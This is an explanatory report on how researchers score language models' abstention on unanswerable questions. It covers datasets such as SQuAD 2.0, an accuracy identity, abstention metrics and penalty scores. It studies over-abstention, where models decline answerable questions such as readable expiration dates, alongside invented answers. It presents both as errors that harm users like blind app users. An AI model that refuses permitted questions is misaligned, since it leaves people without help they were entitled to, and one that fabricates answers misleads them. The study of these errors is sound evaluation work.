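# Separating Error Types When Language Models Face Unanswerable Questions

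## Unanswerable questions and the possible responses to them

Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, now answer questions about documents, photographs and videos as well as about the world at large. Some of these questions have no answer. For example, a user might ask "What breed is the cat?" about a video that shows no cat. The model should abstain, meaning decline to answer because the question is unanswerable, and preferably add that there is no cat in the video.

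*Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes this case. A video model correctly answered no when asked whether there was a cat in the video, but invented an answer when asked for the cat's breed. The model could evidently tell that there was no cat, so poor video understanding does not explain the failure. A test made up only of answerable questions would not reveal it.

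Abstention in this sense excludes refusals on safety grounds, such as declining to explain how to build a weapon. Those questions usually have answers.

### Three senses of "unanswerable"

Even a sensible question can be unanswerable if the source, such as a passage, an image, a video or a company's document collection, lacks the answer. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents more than 31,000 photographs that blind people took with their phones, each with a spoken question. Paid online workers judged about 28% of the questions unanswerable. For example, someone asks for the expiration date on a package or the temperature setting of an oven, but the photograph is too blurred or leaves out the relevant part. Researchers also create such gaps on purpose. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) tests models on questions that require several documents, with one needed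 document missing or the supporting passages replaced by misleading ones.

A question can also have no answer as asked, whatever the source. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Asai and Choi (2020) point out that "What Harry Potter movie came out in 2008" rests on a false premise, because the sixth film was postponed from 2008 to 2009. Other questions leave out something essential. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets for testing abstention, gives the example of an owner whose dog has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give her without mentioning the dog's weight. Nobody knows the answers to questions about unsolved problems and future events. In practice, this differs from a missing detail, since the dog's weight would make the dosage question answerable, while no extra detail will settle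 an open problem. Kirichenko and colleagues also include questions of personal opinion, questions with an unclear intent and questions whose answer has changed since the model's training, and they warn that their categories overlap. The cat question shows this overlap, since the video contains no breed and the question presupposes a cat that is not there.

Finally, a question may have a good answer that this particular model does not know. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured what a model knows by asking Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from Meta, each of a large set of trivia questions ten times. In their main setting, they counted a question as known only if all ten answers were correct. A looser threshold moves some questions from unknown to known, and which questions count as known also depends on the model.

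An example from Asai and Choi shows that a question can be answerable in one of these senses but not in another. A Google user asked when season 2 of the television series *This Is Us* would come out on DVD. The dataset pairs the query with the Wikipedia article on that season, which lacks the date, so the question is unanswerable from the article. It is answerable from world knowledge, since the DVD came out on September 11, 2018. If a model that didn't learn the date in training replies "I don't know", it has abstained correctly given both the article and its own knowledge, but it would lose points on a test of world knowledge for declining an answerable question. If a model told to use only the article states the date from memory, its answer is true but breaks the instruction. Researchers who count errors therefore have to specify which source they use to judge answerability.

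The literature does not always separate defects in the question from gaps in the model's knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) introduced SelfAware, which contains 1,032 unanswerable questions, mostly drawn from sites such as Quora, on which three annotators had to agree. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses these as examples of defective questions, while *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* describes the same dataset as a test of the model's own knowledge. Ren and colleagues separate the two because a model given an ambiguous question should ask the user to clarify it, while a model that lacks a fact should look it up with a search tool.

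### Two decisions and six outcomes

A model that receives a question decides whether to answer and what to answer. Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, draw this distinction for physicians' questions about X-ray and scan reports. The physicians wrote the questions from the referral, before seeing the report, and 154 of the 614 test questions had no answer in the report. A model can be good at finding the right phrase in a report but bad at noticing when there isn't one. An observer can score the two decisions separately, even if the model doesn't make them in separate steps.

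Six outcomes follow. The replies below are invented, and they refer to the video without a cat.

| Question | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there a cat in the video?" (answerable) | "No." | Correct answer |
| "Is there a cat in the video?" | "Yes, on the sofa." | Wrong answer |
| "Is there a cat in the video?" | "The video does not allow me to tell." | Over-abstention |
| "What breed is the cat?" (unanswerable) | "A Siamese." | False answer |
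| "What breed is the cat?" | "I can't tell, because the video shows no cat." | Abstention with the right reason |
| "What breed is the cat?" | "I can't tell, because the cat is too far away." | Wrong-reason abstention |

Over-abstentions and false answers are errors in deciding whether to answer, while wrong answers are errors in deciding what to answer. Common scores don't show this difference. Plain accuracy, for example, gives every kind of error a zero. Even studies that tabulate errors often count both over-abstentions and wrong answers as "false negatives", so *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) splits that category in two.

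The decisions are harder to separate when "unanswerable" means that the model does not know the answer. Ren and colleagues treat a wrong answer to an answerable question as a failure to recognize the model's own limits. On that view, the model should have abstained, so the wrong answer is a failure of the first decision. Someone who judges answerability by a passage or a video would not classify the error that way.

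The right reason for abstaining depends on what is wrong with the question. In *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024) study systems that look up documents before they answer, and set a separate standard for each type of unanswerable request. "Is a pet allowed?" does not specify a place, so asking for clarification is acceptable. If a user asks a text-only system for a photograph, the only acceptable response is to say that the system cannot handle images. Yoon and colleagues note that the stated reason is irrelevant for answerable questions, because there is no true reason to give for abstaining.

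Researchers also disagree about how much hedging counts as abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues count replies that express uncertainty or answer only part of the question as abstentions. Sekharan and colleagues ask the model to abstain by returning an empty pair of brackets, and count little else. A cautious but substantive reply could therefore be an abstention in the first study and an answer in the second.

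### SQuAD 2.0

SQuAD 2.0, the second version of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, made this task standard. The first version paired each question with a Wikipedia paragraph, and the answer was always a phrase in that paragraph. A model could do well by choosing the phrase that looked most relevant, without checking that it answered the question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced the second version, which kept the answerable questions and added 53,775 unanswerable ones about the same paragraphs. A question counts as unanswerable if it can't be answered from its paragraph.

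Crowd workers wrote up to five new questions per paragraph. Each question had to mention things that appear in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible answer of the type the question asks for. These rules prevented unanswerable questions from being identified by unfamiliar vocabulary or by a missing answer type, such as when a question asks for a company and the paragraph names none. For example, a paragraph on the Endangered Species Act mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph does not name the treaty, and "Bald Eagle Protection Act" is the plausible but wrong answer. For both humans and models, roughly half of the false answers matched the plausible answer exactly.

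About a third of the training questions are unanswerable (43,498 of 130,319), compared with about half in the development set (5,945 of 11,873) and the test set (4,332 of 8,862). A model that learns the training proportion will therefore underestimate the share of unanswerable questions at test time.

Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the unanswerable questions by hand. In 21 the writer had swapped a name, number or date, and in 20 the writer had used an antonym. Another 24 asked for something the paragraph does not imply, such as "Who discovered Y. pestis?" after a sentence stating only that a variant of this bacterium caused the Black Death. Seven were answerable. Yatskar (2018), in *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, sorted 230 of the questions differently. About 21% contradict the paragraph, and another 21% are jumbles of real or made-up names that no text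 could answer. Only 16% ask for information a reader might reasonably expect the paragraph to contain. So although the dataset defines answerability by the passage, many of its questions are themselves defective.

Real users ask fewer questions of that sort, and it seems harder to tell whether their questions are answerable. Asai and Choi found that one strong model told answerable from unanswerable questions with 94.1% accuracy on SQuAD 2.0, while another reached 82.5% on Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries. The comparison is rough because the models differ and the Google queries come with whole Wikipedia pages instead of single paragraphs. Still, a high score on SQuAD 2.0 may not mean that a model can judge real users' questions equally well.

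High scores are now common. When Rajpurkar and colleagues released the dataset, the best of the three models they tested scored 66.3 on F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answers and also credits correct abstentions. Humans scored 89.5. By November 2026, Sekharan and colleagues had trained Llama 3.3 70B, a larger Meta model, to an exact match on 94.24% of 10,000 questions, up from 71.39% before that training.

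### Training a model to abstain

*Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) defines alignment as training a model to act in accordance with its user's intention. Here, the user intends the model to answer the questions it can and abstain on the rest. Studies of this kind of alignment compare a base model with an aligned model, which are the same model before and after the training or prompting under study.

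Prompting requires the fewest resources and leaves the model's weights unchanged. For example, Cheng and colleagues put an instruction before each question telling the model to reply only "I don't know" if it does not know the answer. The other methods all involve training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given responses. Cheng and colleagues paired each question their model knew with one of its own correct answers, and each question it did not know with a fixed refusal sentence.

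*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same question and makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Cheng and colleagues marked the correct answer as preferred and "I don't know" as rejected for known questions, and for unknown questions they marked "I don't know" as preferred and the model's incorrect answer as rejected.

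In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score may come from an automatic check of the answer or, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, from a second model trained on people's choices between responses.

### What the errors cost

How strongly to push a model to abstain depends on how much each error harms the person asking. *Say It My Way* (2026) followed blind people who used Be My AI, an app that describes photographs. One participant asked it for the expiration date on a bag of salad and got "February 2024", but did not believe it: "I knew it couldn't be that old." Whether the photograph showed another date or none, this reply was worse than no answer, and a more believable wrong date could have led someone to eat spoiled food.

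If the app had replied that it could not read the date, the user would only have needed to take another photograph, which is usually little trouble. When information was missing from participants' photographs or illegible, sending more photographs resolved 66% of the cases. Yet apps do not reliably give this reply. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), a diary study with blind and low-vision people, the app gave confident-sounding answers even when the text in the photograph was unreadable. It also misread medicine dosages, where taking a second photograph would have been a very easy precaution.

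Over-abstention also harms users. If the date is legible and the app declines to read it, the user must find a sighted person to ask, which the app was supposed to make unnecessary. Giving the wrong reason for abstaining can do similar damage. If the app reports that the bag has no date when the date is just outside the picture, the user may give up instead of turning the bag around.

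## How accuracy merges the errors, and the rates that separate them

On a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, a model's accuracy is the share it handles correctly, by giving the right answer if there is one and abstaining if there isn't. A wrong answer, an over-abstention (abstaining on an answerable question) and a false answer (answering an unanswerable one) each lower accuracy by the same amount. From accuracy alone, a reader can't tell whether a model invents expiration dates or declines to read legible ones.

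### The accuracy identity

Accuracy depends on the share u of test questions that are unanswerable and on three rates that describe the model. The over-abstention rate o is the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains. The attempted accuracy c is the share it gets right among the answerable questions it answers. The false-answer rate f is the share of unanswerable questions it answers.

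A share 1 − u of the test is answerable. The model attempts 1 − o of those questions and gets c of its attempts right, so correct answers make up (1 − u)(1 − o)c of the test. On the unanswerable share u, the model abstains 1 − f of the time, so correct abstentions make up u(1 − f). Adding the two gives

accuracy = (1 − u)(1 − o)c + u(1 − f)

This follows from how the rates are defined, so it holds for any model and any test if all the rates come from the same questions and every response falls into exactly one category. It also assumes that the grader accepts every abstention on an unanswerable question, even when the model gives the wrong reason for abstaining. If the grader gives partial credit for answers, c becomes the average score of the attempts.

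Two extreme strategies show how much accuracy depends on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. A model that always abstains has o = 1 and f = 0, so its accuracy is u. A model that never abstains has o = 0 and f = 1, so its accuracy is (1 − u)c. On the SQuAD 2.0 test set, a model that always abstains scores 48.9 without reading any of the paragraphs. Rajpurkar and colleagues pointed out that the best model they tested, which scored 66.3, was closer to this baseline than to the human score.

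The identity also implies that abstaining more raises accuracy only if the false answers this prevents outnumber the correct answers it gives up. Each unanswerable question the model newly declines adds a correct response, and each answerable question it declines but would have got right subtracts one. Declining an answerable question it would have got wrong leaves accuracy unchanged, because the wrong answer becomes an over-abstention, which is also an error. The net effect depends partly on how many unanswerable questions the test contains.

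### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose two systems take a test of 1,000 questions, half of them unanswerable.

| Outcome | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 400 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 75 | 50 |
| Over-abstentions | 25 | 250 |
| Correct abstentions | 200 | 400 |
| False answers | 300 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |

System X abstains on 25 of the 500 answerable questions, so o = 5%. It gets 400 of its 475 attempts right, so c = 84.2%, and it answers 300 of the 500 unanswerable questions, so f = 60%. System Y has o = 250/500 = 50%, c = 200/250 = 80% and f = 100/500 = 20%. The two are about equally accurate on the answerable questions they attempt, but X more often makes up answers to unanswerable questions and Y more often abstains on answerable ones.

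If these rates stay the same and only the mix of questions changes, the two systems can swap accuracy scores. When 10% of the 1,000 questions are unanswerable, X gets 720 answers and 40 abstentions right, for an accuracy of 76%, while Y gets 360 answers and 80 abstentions right, for 44%. When 90% are unanswerable, X gets 80 answers and 360 abstentions right, for 44%, while Y gets 40 answers and 720 abstentions right, for 76%.

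X leads by 40 points on answerable questions and Y leads by 40 points on unanswerable ones, so they tie at 60% only because the two kinds are equally common. In general, two such systems tie when the share of unanswerable questions equals the lead on answerable questions divided by the sum of both leads. If one system leads on both kinds, it has higher accuracy whatever the mix.

This calculation assumes that o, c and f stay the same when the mix of questions changes. That is reasonable if the model sees one question at a time and nobody adjusts it to the new mix, but people often do adjust it. The models that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested estimate the probability that a question has no answer and abstain if that probability exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold to maximize the score on the development set. With fewer unanswerable questions in that set, a higher threshold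 would probably have scored best.

### The same effect in published results

*Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a small Alibaba model that reads text and images, on 847 answerable and 244 unanswerable questions about long documents. Prompting the model to reply "Not answerable" if the evidence did not contain the answer raised abstention on the unanswerable questions from 45.5% to 74.6%. It also raised over-abstention from 6.2% to 27.7%, and the share of answerable questions answered correctly fell from 52.5% to 41.4%.

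Did the instruction help? With 22.4% of the questions unanswerable, the identity gives an overall accuracy of 50.9% without the instruction and 48.8% with it. On an even split, the same rates would give 49.0% and 58.0%. The break-even share is about 28%, so a test with slightly more unanswerable questions would have reversed the verdict. (The mix is somewhat artificial, because the model received the right pages for answerable questions and three retrieved pages for unanswerable ones.)

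Accuracy barely reflects abstention when very few test items are unanswerable. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) tested models that choose among listed options without generating text. Only 382 of their 10,027 test items, or 3.8%, are unanswerable, so a model that went from abstaining on all of these to answering all of them would lose only 3.8 points of accuracy. Two of the comparison models, SmolLM2-1.7B and a single-pass version of Ouro-1.4B, had nearly equal accuracy, at 58.4% and 58.6%. Gan and colleagues also measured how often a model is more confident on an item that includes the key evidence than on one that lacks it. The two models scored 76.5% and 83.7% on this measure, where guessing would give 50%.

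Unanswerable questions can also be easy to get right. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) tested AI agents on simulated environments they had explored. For questions about directions and connections between places, the agents had often not visited the locations they needed to see, but they could still score by replying that the question was unanswerable. The share of correct responses that came from unanswerable questions varied a lot between models.

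Near-ties like that of X and Y occur in practice. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of getting GPT-4.1 to abstain. On a set of academic multiple-choice questions, half of them unanswerable, a method in which several models collaborate reached 68.7% accuracy and the paper's own method reached 69.6%. The collaborating models were correct on 74.1% of the answerable questions and 63.2% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 87.0% and 52.2% for the paper's method. The two methods differ by less than a point in overall accuracy but by more than ten points on each type of question, and a developer might well prefer the lower-ranked one because it does better on unanswerable questions.

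The identity is also useful for checking such tables. If a study reports overall accuracy and the accuracy on each kind of question, we can solve for u, the share of questions that are unanswerable. Every method tested on the same questions should give the same value. For the academic questions just described, both methods give 50%. On KUQ, another dataset in the same study, the collaboration method's figures give 35%, while a debate-based method's give 20%. Rounding can't explain a gap that large, so the overall accuracy on KUQ must use a different question count or scoring rule from the accuracies on each kind of question.

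### What the common measures count

Researchers compute many rates from the five counts. The table gives the numerator and denominator of the main ones and their values for Systems X and Y on the even split.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-answer rate (f) | False answers | Unanswerable questions | 60% | 20% |
| Over-abstention rate (o), or false-unknown rate | Over-abstentions | Answerable questions | 5% | 50% |
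| Attempted accuracy (c), or conditional accuracy | Correct answers | Answerable questions that the model answers | 84.2% | 80% |
| HasAns, exact match | Correct answers | Answerable questions | 80% | 40% |
| NoAns, or abstention recall | Correct abstentions | Unanswerable questions | 40% | 80% |
| Abstention precision | Correct abstentions | All abstentions | 88.9% | 61.5% |
| Abstention F1 | Twice the correct abstentions | All abstentions plus all unanswerable questions | 55.2% | 69.6% |
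| Abstention rate | All abstentions | All questions | 22.5% | 65% |
| Abstain-QA precision | Correct answers | All answers | 51.6% | 57.1% |

Measures whose denominator contains only answerable or only unanswerable questions do not change with u. Other measures do, so they are comparable across datasets only if the datasets have similar values of u.

### HasAns and NoAns

The simplest remedy is to score answerable and unanswerable questions separately, as the official scoring script for SQuAD 2.0 does. Hugging Face's *Metric Card for SQuAD v2* lists the script's outputs, which include exact match and F1 for the whole set, for the questions that have answers (HasAns), and for those that don't (NoAns), plus the number of questions in each group. Anyone can use these numbers to recompute the overall score for a different mix of questions.

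NoAns equals 1 − f. Exact match and F1 are identical on unanswerable questions, since an abstention earns full credit and any other response earns none. Only answerable questions allow partial credit, so the 2.9-point gap between the exact match (63.4) and F1 (66.3) of Rajpurkar and colleagues' best model comes entirely from the 51% of test questions that are answerable. On those questions alone, the gap is nearly 6 points.

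HasAns equals (1 − o) times the average score of the attempted answers, so it still merges over-abstentions with wrong answers. The document study shows how misleading this can be. Besides the plain abstention instruction, it tested a prompt that asked Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step before answering or abstaining. With this prompt, the model answered 53.0% of the answerable questions correctly, almost the same as the 52.5% with no instruction, but it abstained on 19.9% of them instead of 6.2%. Dividing the share correct by the share attempted gives an attempted accuracy of about 66%, up from 56%. (Both figures are approximate because one grading pass judged correctness and another judged abstention.) The model attempted fewer questions but answered those more accurately, and the two changes cancelled in the HasAns score. For this reason, Sinha and McDonald report both the score over all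 answerable questions and the score over attempted ones.

NoAns leaves one thing merged as well: an abstention earns full credit whatever reason the model gives for it.

The SQuAD script also reports the best score that any abstention threshold would have produced. This score is an upper limit, because finding the threshold requires the answer key. The limit applies only to the mix of questions in the file.

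### Precision, recall and F1 for abstention

Another approach scores abstention as a detection task. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, which is the same as NoAns. Precision is the share of abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. F1 here is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and is a different measure from the word-overlap F1 that SQuAD uses to score answers.

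Precision tells a user how much to trust an "I can't tell". When System X abstains on the even split, the question really is unanswerable 89% of the time. But this figure depends heavily on the mix. In terms of the rates,

precision = u(1 − f) / [u(1 − f) + (1 − u)o]

If only 10% of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, X makes 40 correct abstentions and 45 over-abstentions, and its precision drops to 47%. X still declines only one answerable question in twenty, but there are now many more answerable questions for it to decline. A company whose customers rarely ask unanswerable questions should therefore expect lower precision than that measured on a balanced benchmark.

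F1 has the same problem. Y beats X by 69.6% to 55.2% on the even split, but X beats Y by 43% to 25% when 10% of the questions are unanswerable. F1 also rewards indiscriminate abstention when unanswerable questions are common. A model that abstains on everything has perfect recall and a precision of u, the share of unanswerable questions, so its F1 is 2u/(1 + u). On the even split, that is 66.7%, well above X's score.

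Abstention precision, recall and F1 don't depend on whether the model's answers are right. If all 400 of X's correct answers were wrong instead, its scores on these three measures would stay the same.

### Answerability as a yes-or-no classification

Some studies deliberately ignore the content of the answers and score only whether the model was right to answer or abstain. In *PeerQA*, Baumgärtner, Briscoe and Gurevych (2025) took questions from peer reviews of scientific papers and asked the papers' authors to answer them from the published text or mark them unanswerable. Their answerability test has 383 answerable and 112 unanswerable questions. A model passes on an answerable question if it gives any answer at all, and on an unanswerable one if it replies "No Answer".

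Because the answerable questions are so numerous, Baumgärtner and colleagues report macro-F1, the equally weighted average of the F1 for detecting unanswerable questions and the F1 for detecting answerable ones. The answerable F1 counts each answerable question that the model attempts as a correct detection. System X answers 775 questions in total, including 475 of the 500 answerable ones, so its answerable F1 is 2 × 475 / (775 + 500), or 74.5%. Y's is 58.8%. Macro-F1 is 64.8% for X and 64.2% for Y.

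So a measure designed to judge only the decision to answer can still give almost the same score to a system that answers too often and one that abstains too often. The recall for each class, which is 1 − o for answerable questions and 1 − f for unanswerable ones, shows the difference. On PeerQA, the recalls showed that Mistral and Command-R tended to answer too often, while the Llama and GPT models tended to abstain too often.

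Class precision is harder to interpret because it depends on the mix of questions. All the PeerQA models had much higher precision on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. But about 77% of the questions are answerable, so a model that decided by coin flip would have a precision of about 77% for "answerable" and 23% for "unanswerable". At least some of the gap would therefore appear even if the models judged both kinds equally well.

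Baumgärtner and colleagues measured answer quality in a separate run without the option of replying "No Answer", so every model had to attempt every answerable question. This measure differs from attempted accuracy as defined above because it includes questions that the model would have declined if it could. Its advantage is that all models are scored on the same questions.

### The Abstain-QA matrix

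Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues tried to cover both decisions with one table of outcomes in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024). Their dataset, Abstain-QA, has 2,900 multiple-choice questions, each with five options, including "I Don't Know/None of the Above". They made half the questions unanswerable by replacing the correct option with a plausible wrong one, so whether a question is answerable depends on the listed options. The questions come from MMLU, a set of school and professional exams, from Pop-QA, which asks simple facts about people and works, and from a new set on Carnatic music, the classical music of South India.

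In their matrix, correct answers are true positives, correct abstentions are true negatives, and over-abstentions are false negatives. Wrong answers and false answers both count as false positives. Sekharan and colleagues objected to a different usage, which groups wrong answers with over-abstentions, so a "false negative" in one paper may not be one in another.

Madhusudhan and colleagues use the matrix to compute accuracy on answerable questions, (1 − o)c, and on unanswerable questions, 1 − f. They also compute the abstention rate, which merges good abstentions with bad ones, and precision, the share of all answers that are correct. This precision is unrelated to abstention precision. A user can use it to judge how often to believe the model's answers, again for a particular mix of questions.

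Precision combines wrong answers to answerable questions with false answers to unanswerable ones, but the published figures let us separate them. Half of the questions are unanswerable, so the abstention rate is the average of o and 1 − f, and o follows by subtraction. With no special instruction to abstain, GPT-4 Turbo had a precision of 44.8% on the MMLU questions and 30.1% on Carnatic music. For every 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, it gave about 21 wrong answers and 74 false answers on MMLU, and about 44 wrong answers and 67 false answers on Carnatic music. Its lower precision on music therefore came from not knowing the subject, since it was slightly less prone to answer the unanswerable questions there.

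Two other results on the MMLU questions closely resemble Systems X and Y. With a prompt that warns of the consequences of wrong answers, GPT-4 32k got 78.6% of the answerable questions right and abstained on 26.4% of the unanswerable ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, given the same warning and an instruction to reason step by step, got 42.8% of the answerable questions right and abstained on 65.4% of the unanswerable ones. Their precision was nearly identical, at 46.0% and 46.5%, and so was their overall accuracy, at 52.5% and 54.1%. But the published figures imply that GPT-4 32k declined about 2% of the answerable questions and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 42%, so comparing the two by precision or accuracy would miss a twentyfold difference in over-abstention.

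### The false-unknown rate and conditional accuracy

To separate wrong answers from over-abstentions, a study has to report o and c individually. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) do this in *Abstain-R1*, where they call o the false-unknown rate and c the conditional accuracy. They used reinforcement learning to teach a small model, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions and explain what is missing. The trained model, also called Abstain-R1, has a false-unknown rate of 20.4%, so it answers 79.6% of answerable questions. Its conditional accuracy is 71.9%, and multiplying 79.6% by 71.9% gives 57.2%, its reported accuracy on answerable questions.

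In one training variant, Liang and colleagues removed the penalty for over-abstention, and accuracy on answerable questions was 46.1%, about 11 points lower than with the full penalty. The factorization shows that the entire loss came from declining too many questions, since the two versions were equally accurate when they answered. Without the penalty, the model had a false-unknown rate of 36.2%, so it attempted 63.8% of the questions, and dividing 46.1% by 63.8% gives a conditional accuracy of 72.3%.

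Conditional accuracy can also mislead, because it rises when a model abstains on hard questions, even if the model has learned nothing. A model could reach 100% by answering only the ten easiest questions on the test. Suppose System X becomes more cautious and declines another 100 answerable questions, of which it would have got 50 right. It now has 350 correct answers in 375 attempts, so its conditional accuracy rises from 84.2% to 93.3%, even though its remaining answers are unchanged and it has 50 fewer correct ones. Its accuracy rises because the answers it gave up were right only half the time, well below its average.

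Whether this is an improvement depends on what the abstentions replaced. If they mostly replaced wrong answers, users have lost little. But suppose System Y were X with an instruction to be careful. Y has 200 fewer correct answers than X and only 25 fewer wrong ones, so about 89% of the answers it gave up would have been right. That share is higher than X's conditional accuracy, so Y's conditional accuracy is lower than X's.

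The document study is close to the neutral case. The plain abstention instruction raised Qwen3-VL-8B's over-abstention by 21.5 points and lowered its accuracy on answerable questions by 11.1 points. If its other answers stayed the same, roughly half of the answers it gave up were correct. Its attempted accuracy before the instruction was 56%, so its selection of questions to decline was barely better than random. Attempted accuracy therefore changed by only about a point.

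A change in caution can't fully explain Abstain-R1's higher conditional accuracy. Conditional accuracy rose from 60.1% to 71.9% after training, but the share of answerable questions answered correctly also rose, from 48.8% to 57.2%. Declining more questions can't add correct answers, so the trained model must be getting some questions right that the original either got wrong or declined. Finding out which requires comparing the two models question by question, not just their averages.

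The same caution applies when comparing models. Each model's conditional accuracy covers only the questions it answered, so the model with the higher figure may just have answered easier ones. Reporting the over-abstention rate as well at least shows what share of the answerable questions each model declined, and so how much this selection could have affected its accuracy.

### A test with the answers removed

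*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) provides recent evidence that accuracy and the rate of false answers don't always move together in practice. Its method, answer pooling, combines the options from several multiple-choice questions about the same passage into one list, and the model must match each question to its answer. To make a question unanswerable, the researchers delete only its correct answer from the list. No one has to write new questions or judge free-form replies, because the researchers know which answers are missing.

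The test used QuALITY, a benchmark with long passages. Each group of five questions shared a pool of 20 options, and two of the five correct answers were then deleted from the pool. Eleven models answered the questions, with instructions to write "none" if a question's answer was not among the options. Extended reasoning was switched off or at its lowest setting, so the results probably understate what some of the models can do.

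Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had nearly the same accuracy on the questions that still had an answer, at 0.750 and 0.753. But their false-answer rates, which measure how often a model answers a question with no correct option, were 0.278 and 0.698, a gap of 0.42. The gap was 0.44 when Eltahir and colleagues kept only the groups in which a check by three models, including these two, had flagged no question as ambiguous.

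Accuracy here means accuracy on answerable questions, the equivalent of HasAns. The two models score nearly the same on it because Gemini 3.6 Flash abstained on more of the answerable questions than Flash-Lite (14.4% against 4.6%) but got more of its attempts right (about 88% against about 79%). Overall accuracy would have separated the models, since it also counts the unanswerable questions, which made up 40% of the total. Calculated from the identity, it is 74% for 3.6 Flash and 57% for Flash-Lite.

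Most of the other models hardly abstained. Seven of the eight models with downloadable weights answered between 87% and 100% of the unanswerable questions. Qwen3-32B, for example, had an over-abstention rate of zero but a false-answer rate of 99.3%. Rates also varied by subject for the same model. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the eleven, gave false answers to 17% of the unanswerable questions on QuALITY and to 38% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

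The researchers then asked the same questions one at a time in the usual multiple-choice format, with "None of these answers is correct" as one of the options. The false-answer rate fell for every model, from an average of 76% to 38%. Over-abstention rose for ten of the eleven models, from an average of 6% to 17%. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, false answers fell from 27.8% to 12.0% while over-abstentions rose from 14.4% to 27.0%.

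The improvement could have come from either of two changes, because the version that printed "none" as an option also went back from a shared pool to separate short lists. A third version helps to separate their effects. It used short lists and allowed the model to write "none" but didn't print it as an option, and the average false-answer rate was 57%. So about half of the improvement came from the shorter lists and half from printing the option. These shares differed greatly between models. The shorter lists alone reduced Flash-Lite's rate from 70% to 30%, and printing the option reduced it only to 24%. Qwen3-8B still gave false answers 98% of the time when it had to write "none" itself, compared with 46% when it could select it.

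## Scores that weigh the errors against each other

When each of two systems has a lower rate of a different type of error, the rates alone don't show which system is better. A buyer still has to choose one, a leaderboard has to rank them, and reinforcement learning needs a single reward for each response. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, says in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that its composite score is a helpful way to compare models but may not suit every use. Any such score gives each type of error a weight, and the weights determine when a model that maximizes the score should abstain.

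### When answering pays

Take a test on which every question has an answer, and give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −c for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average. This beats the 0 points for abstaining when

p > c/(1 + c)

A penalty of 1 therefore makes answering worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%, a penalty of 3 when it is above 75%, and a penalty of 9 when it is above 90%. Plain accuracy sets c = 0, so even a wild guess raises the expected score.

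Accuracy can reward abstaining when some questions are unanswerable and a correct abstention earns a point, as a correct answer does. Let q be the chance that the question is unanswerable and a the chance that an answer would be correct. Abstaining earns q points on average and answering earns a, so accuracy rewards answering when a exceeds q. Suppose the chance is 40% that a question is unanswerable, 45% that the model's best answer is right, and 15% that the question has some other answer. The model should answer, because 45% exceeds 40%. If q were above 50%, the model should always abstain, because a cannot exceed 1 − q.

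Deducting c points for wrong and false answers raises the bar to

a > (q + c)/(1 + c)

With c = 1, the model in the example would need a 70% chance of being correct, so it should abstain.

Systems X and Y each handled 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, but the same penalty gives them different scores. X gave 375 wrong or false answers and Y gave 150, so with c = 1, X scores 225 points and Y scores 450. A system that abstained on every question would score 500, more than either.

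Y's lead depends on which error is penalized and on the mix of questions. If the score deducted a point for each over-abstention instead, X would get 575 points and Y 350. If it deducted a point for each wrong or false answer but only 10% of the questions were unanswerable, X would lead 565 to 330, and Y would overtake it only at a penalty above about 3.8 points. A developer who can't decide on a penalty can set a separate limit on each type of error.

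### Penalty scores in use

*TrustSQL* (2024) uses this kind of score for systems that turn a question into a database query in the language SQL. Some of its questions are infeasible, meaning that the system should abstain because no query can answer them. Its reliability score is

(correct queries + correct abstentions − c × (wrong queries + queries for infeasible questions)) / all questions

Abstaining on a feasible question earns 0, so the score equals accuracy minus c times the share of wrong and false answers. At c = 1, X and Y would get 0.225 and 0.45. A system that always abstains gets the same score at any penalty. In the strictest setting, where c exceeds N − 1 on a test of N questions, a single mistake makes the whole score negative even if everything else is right. On 1,000 questions, a system in that setting should answer only when it is more than 99.9% sure.

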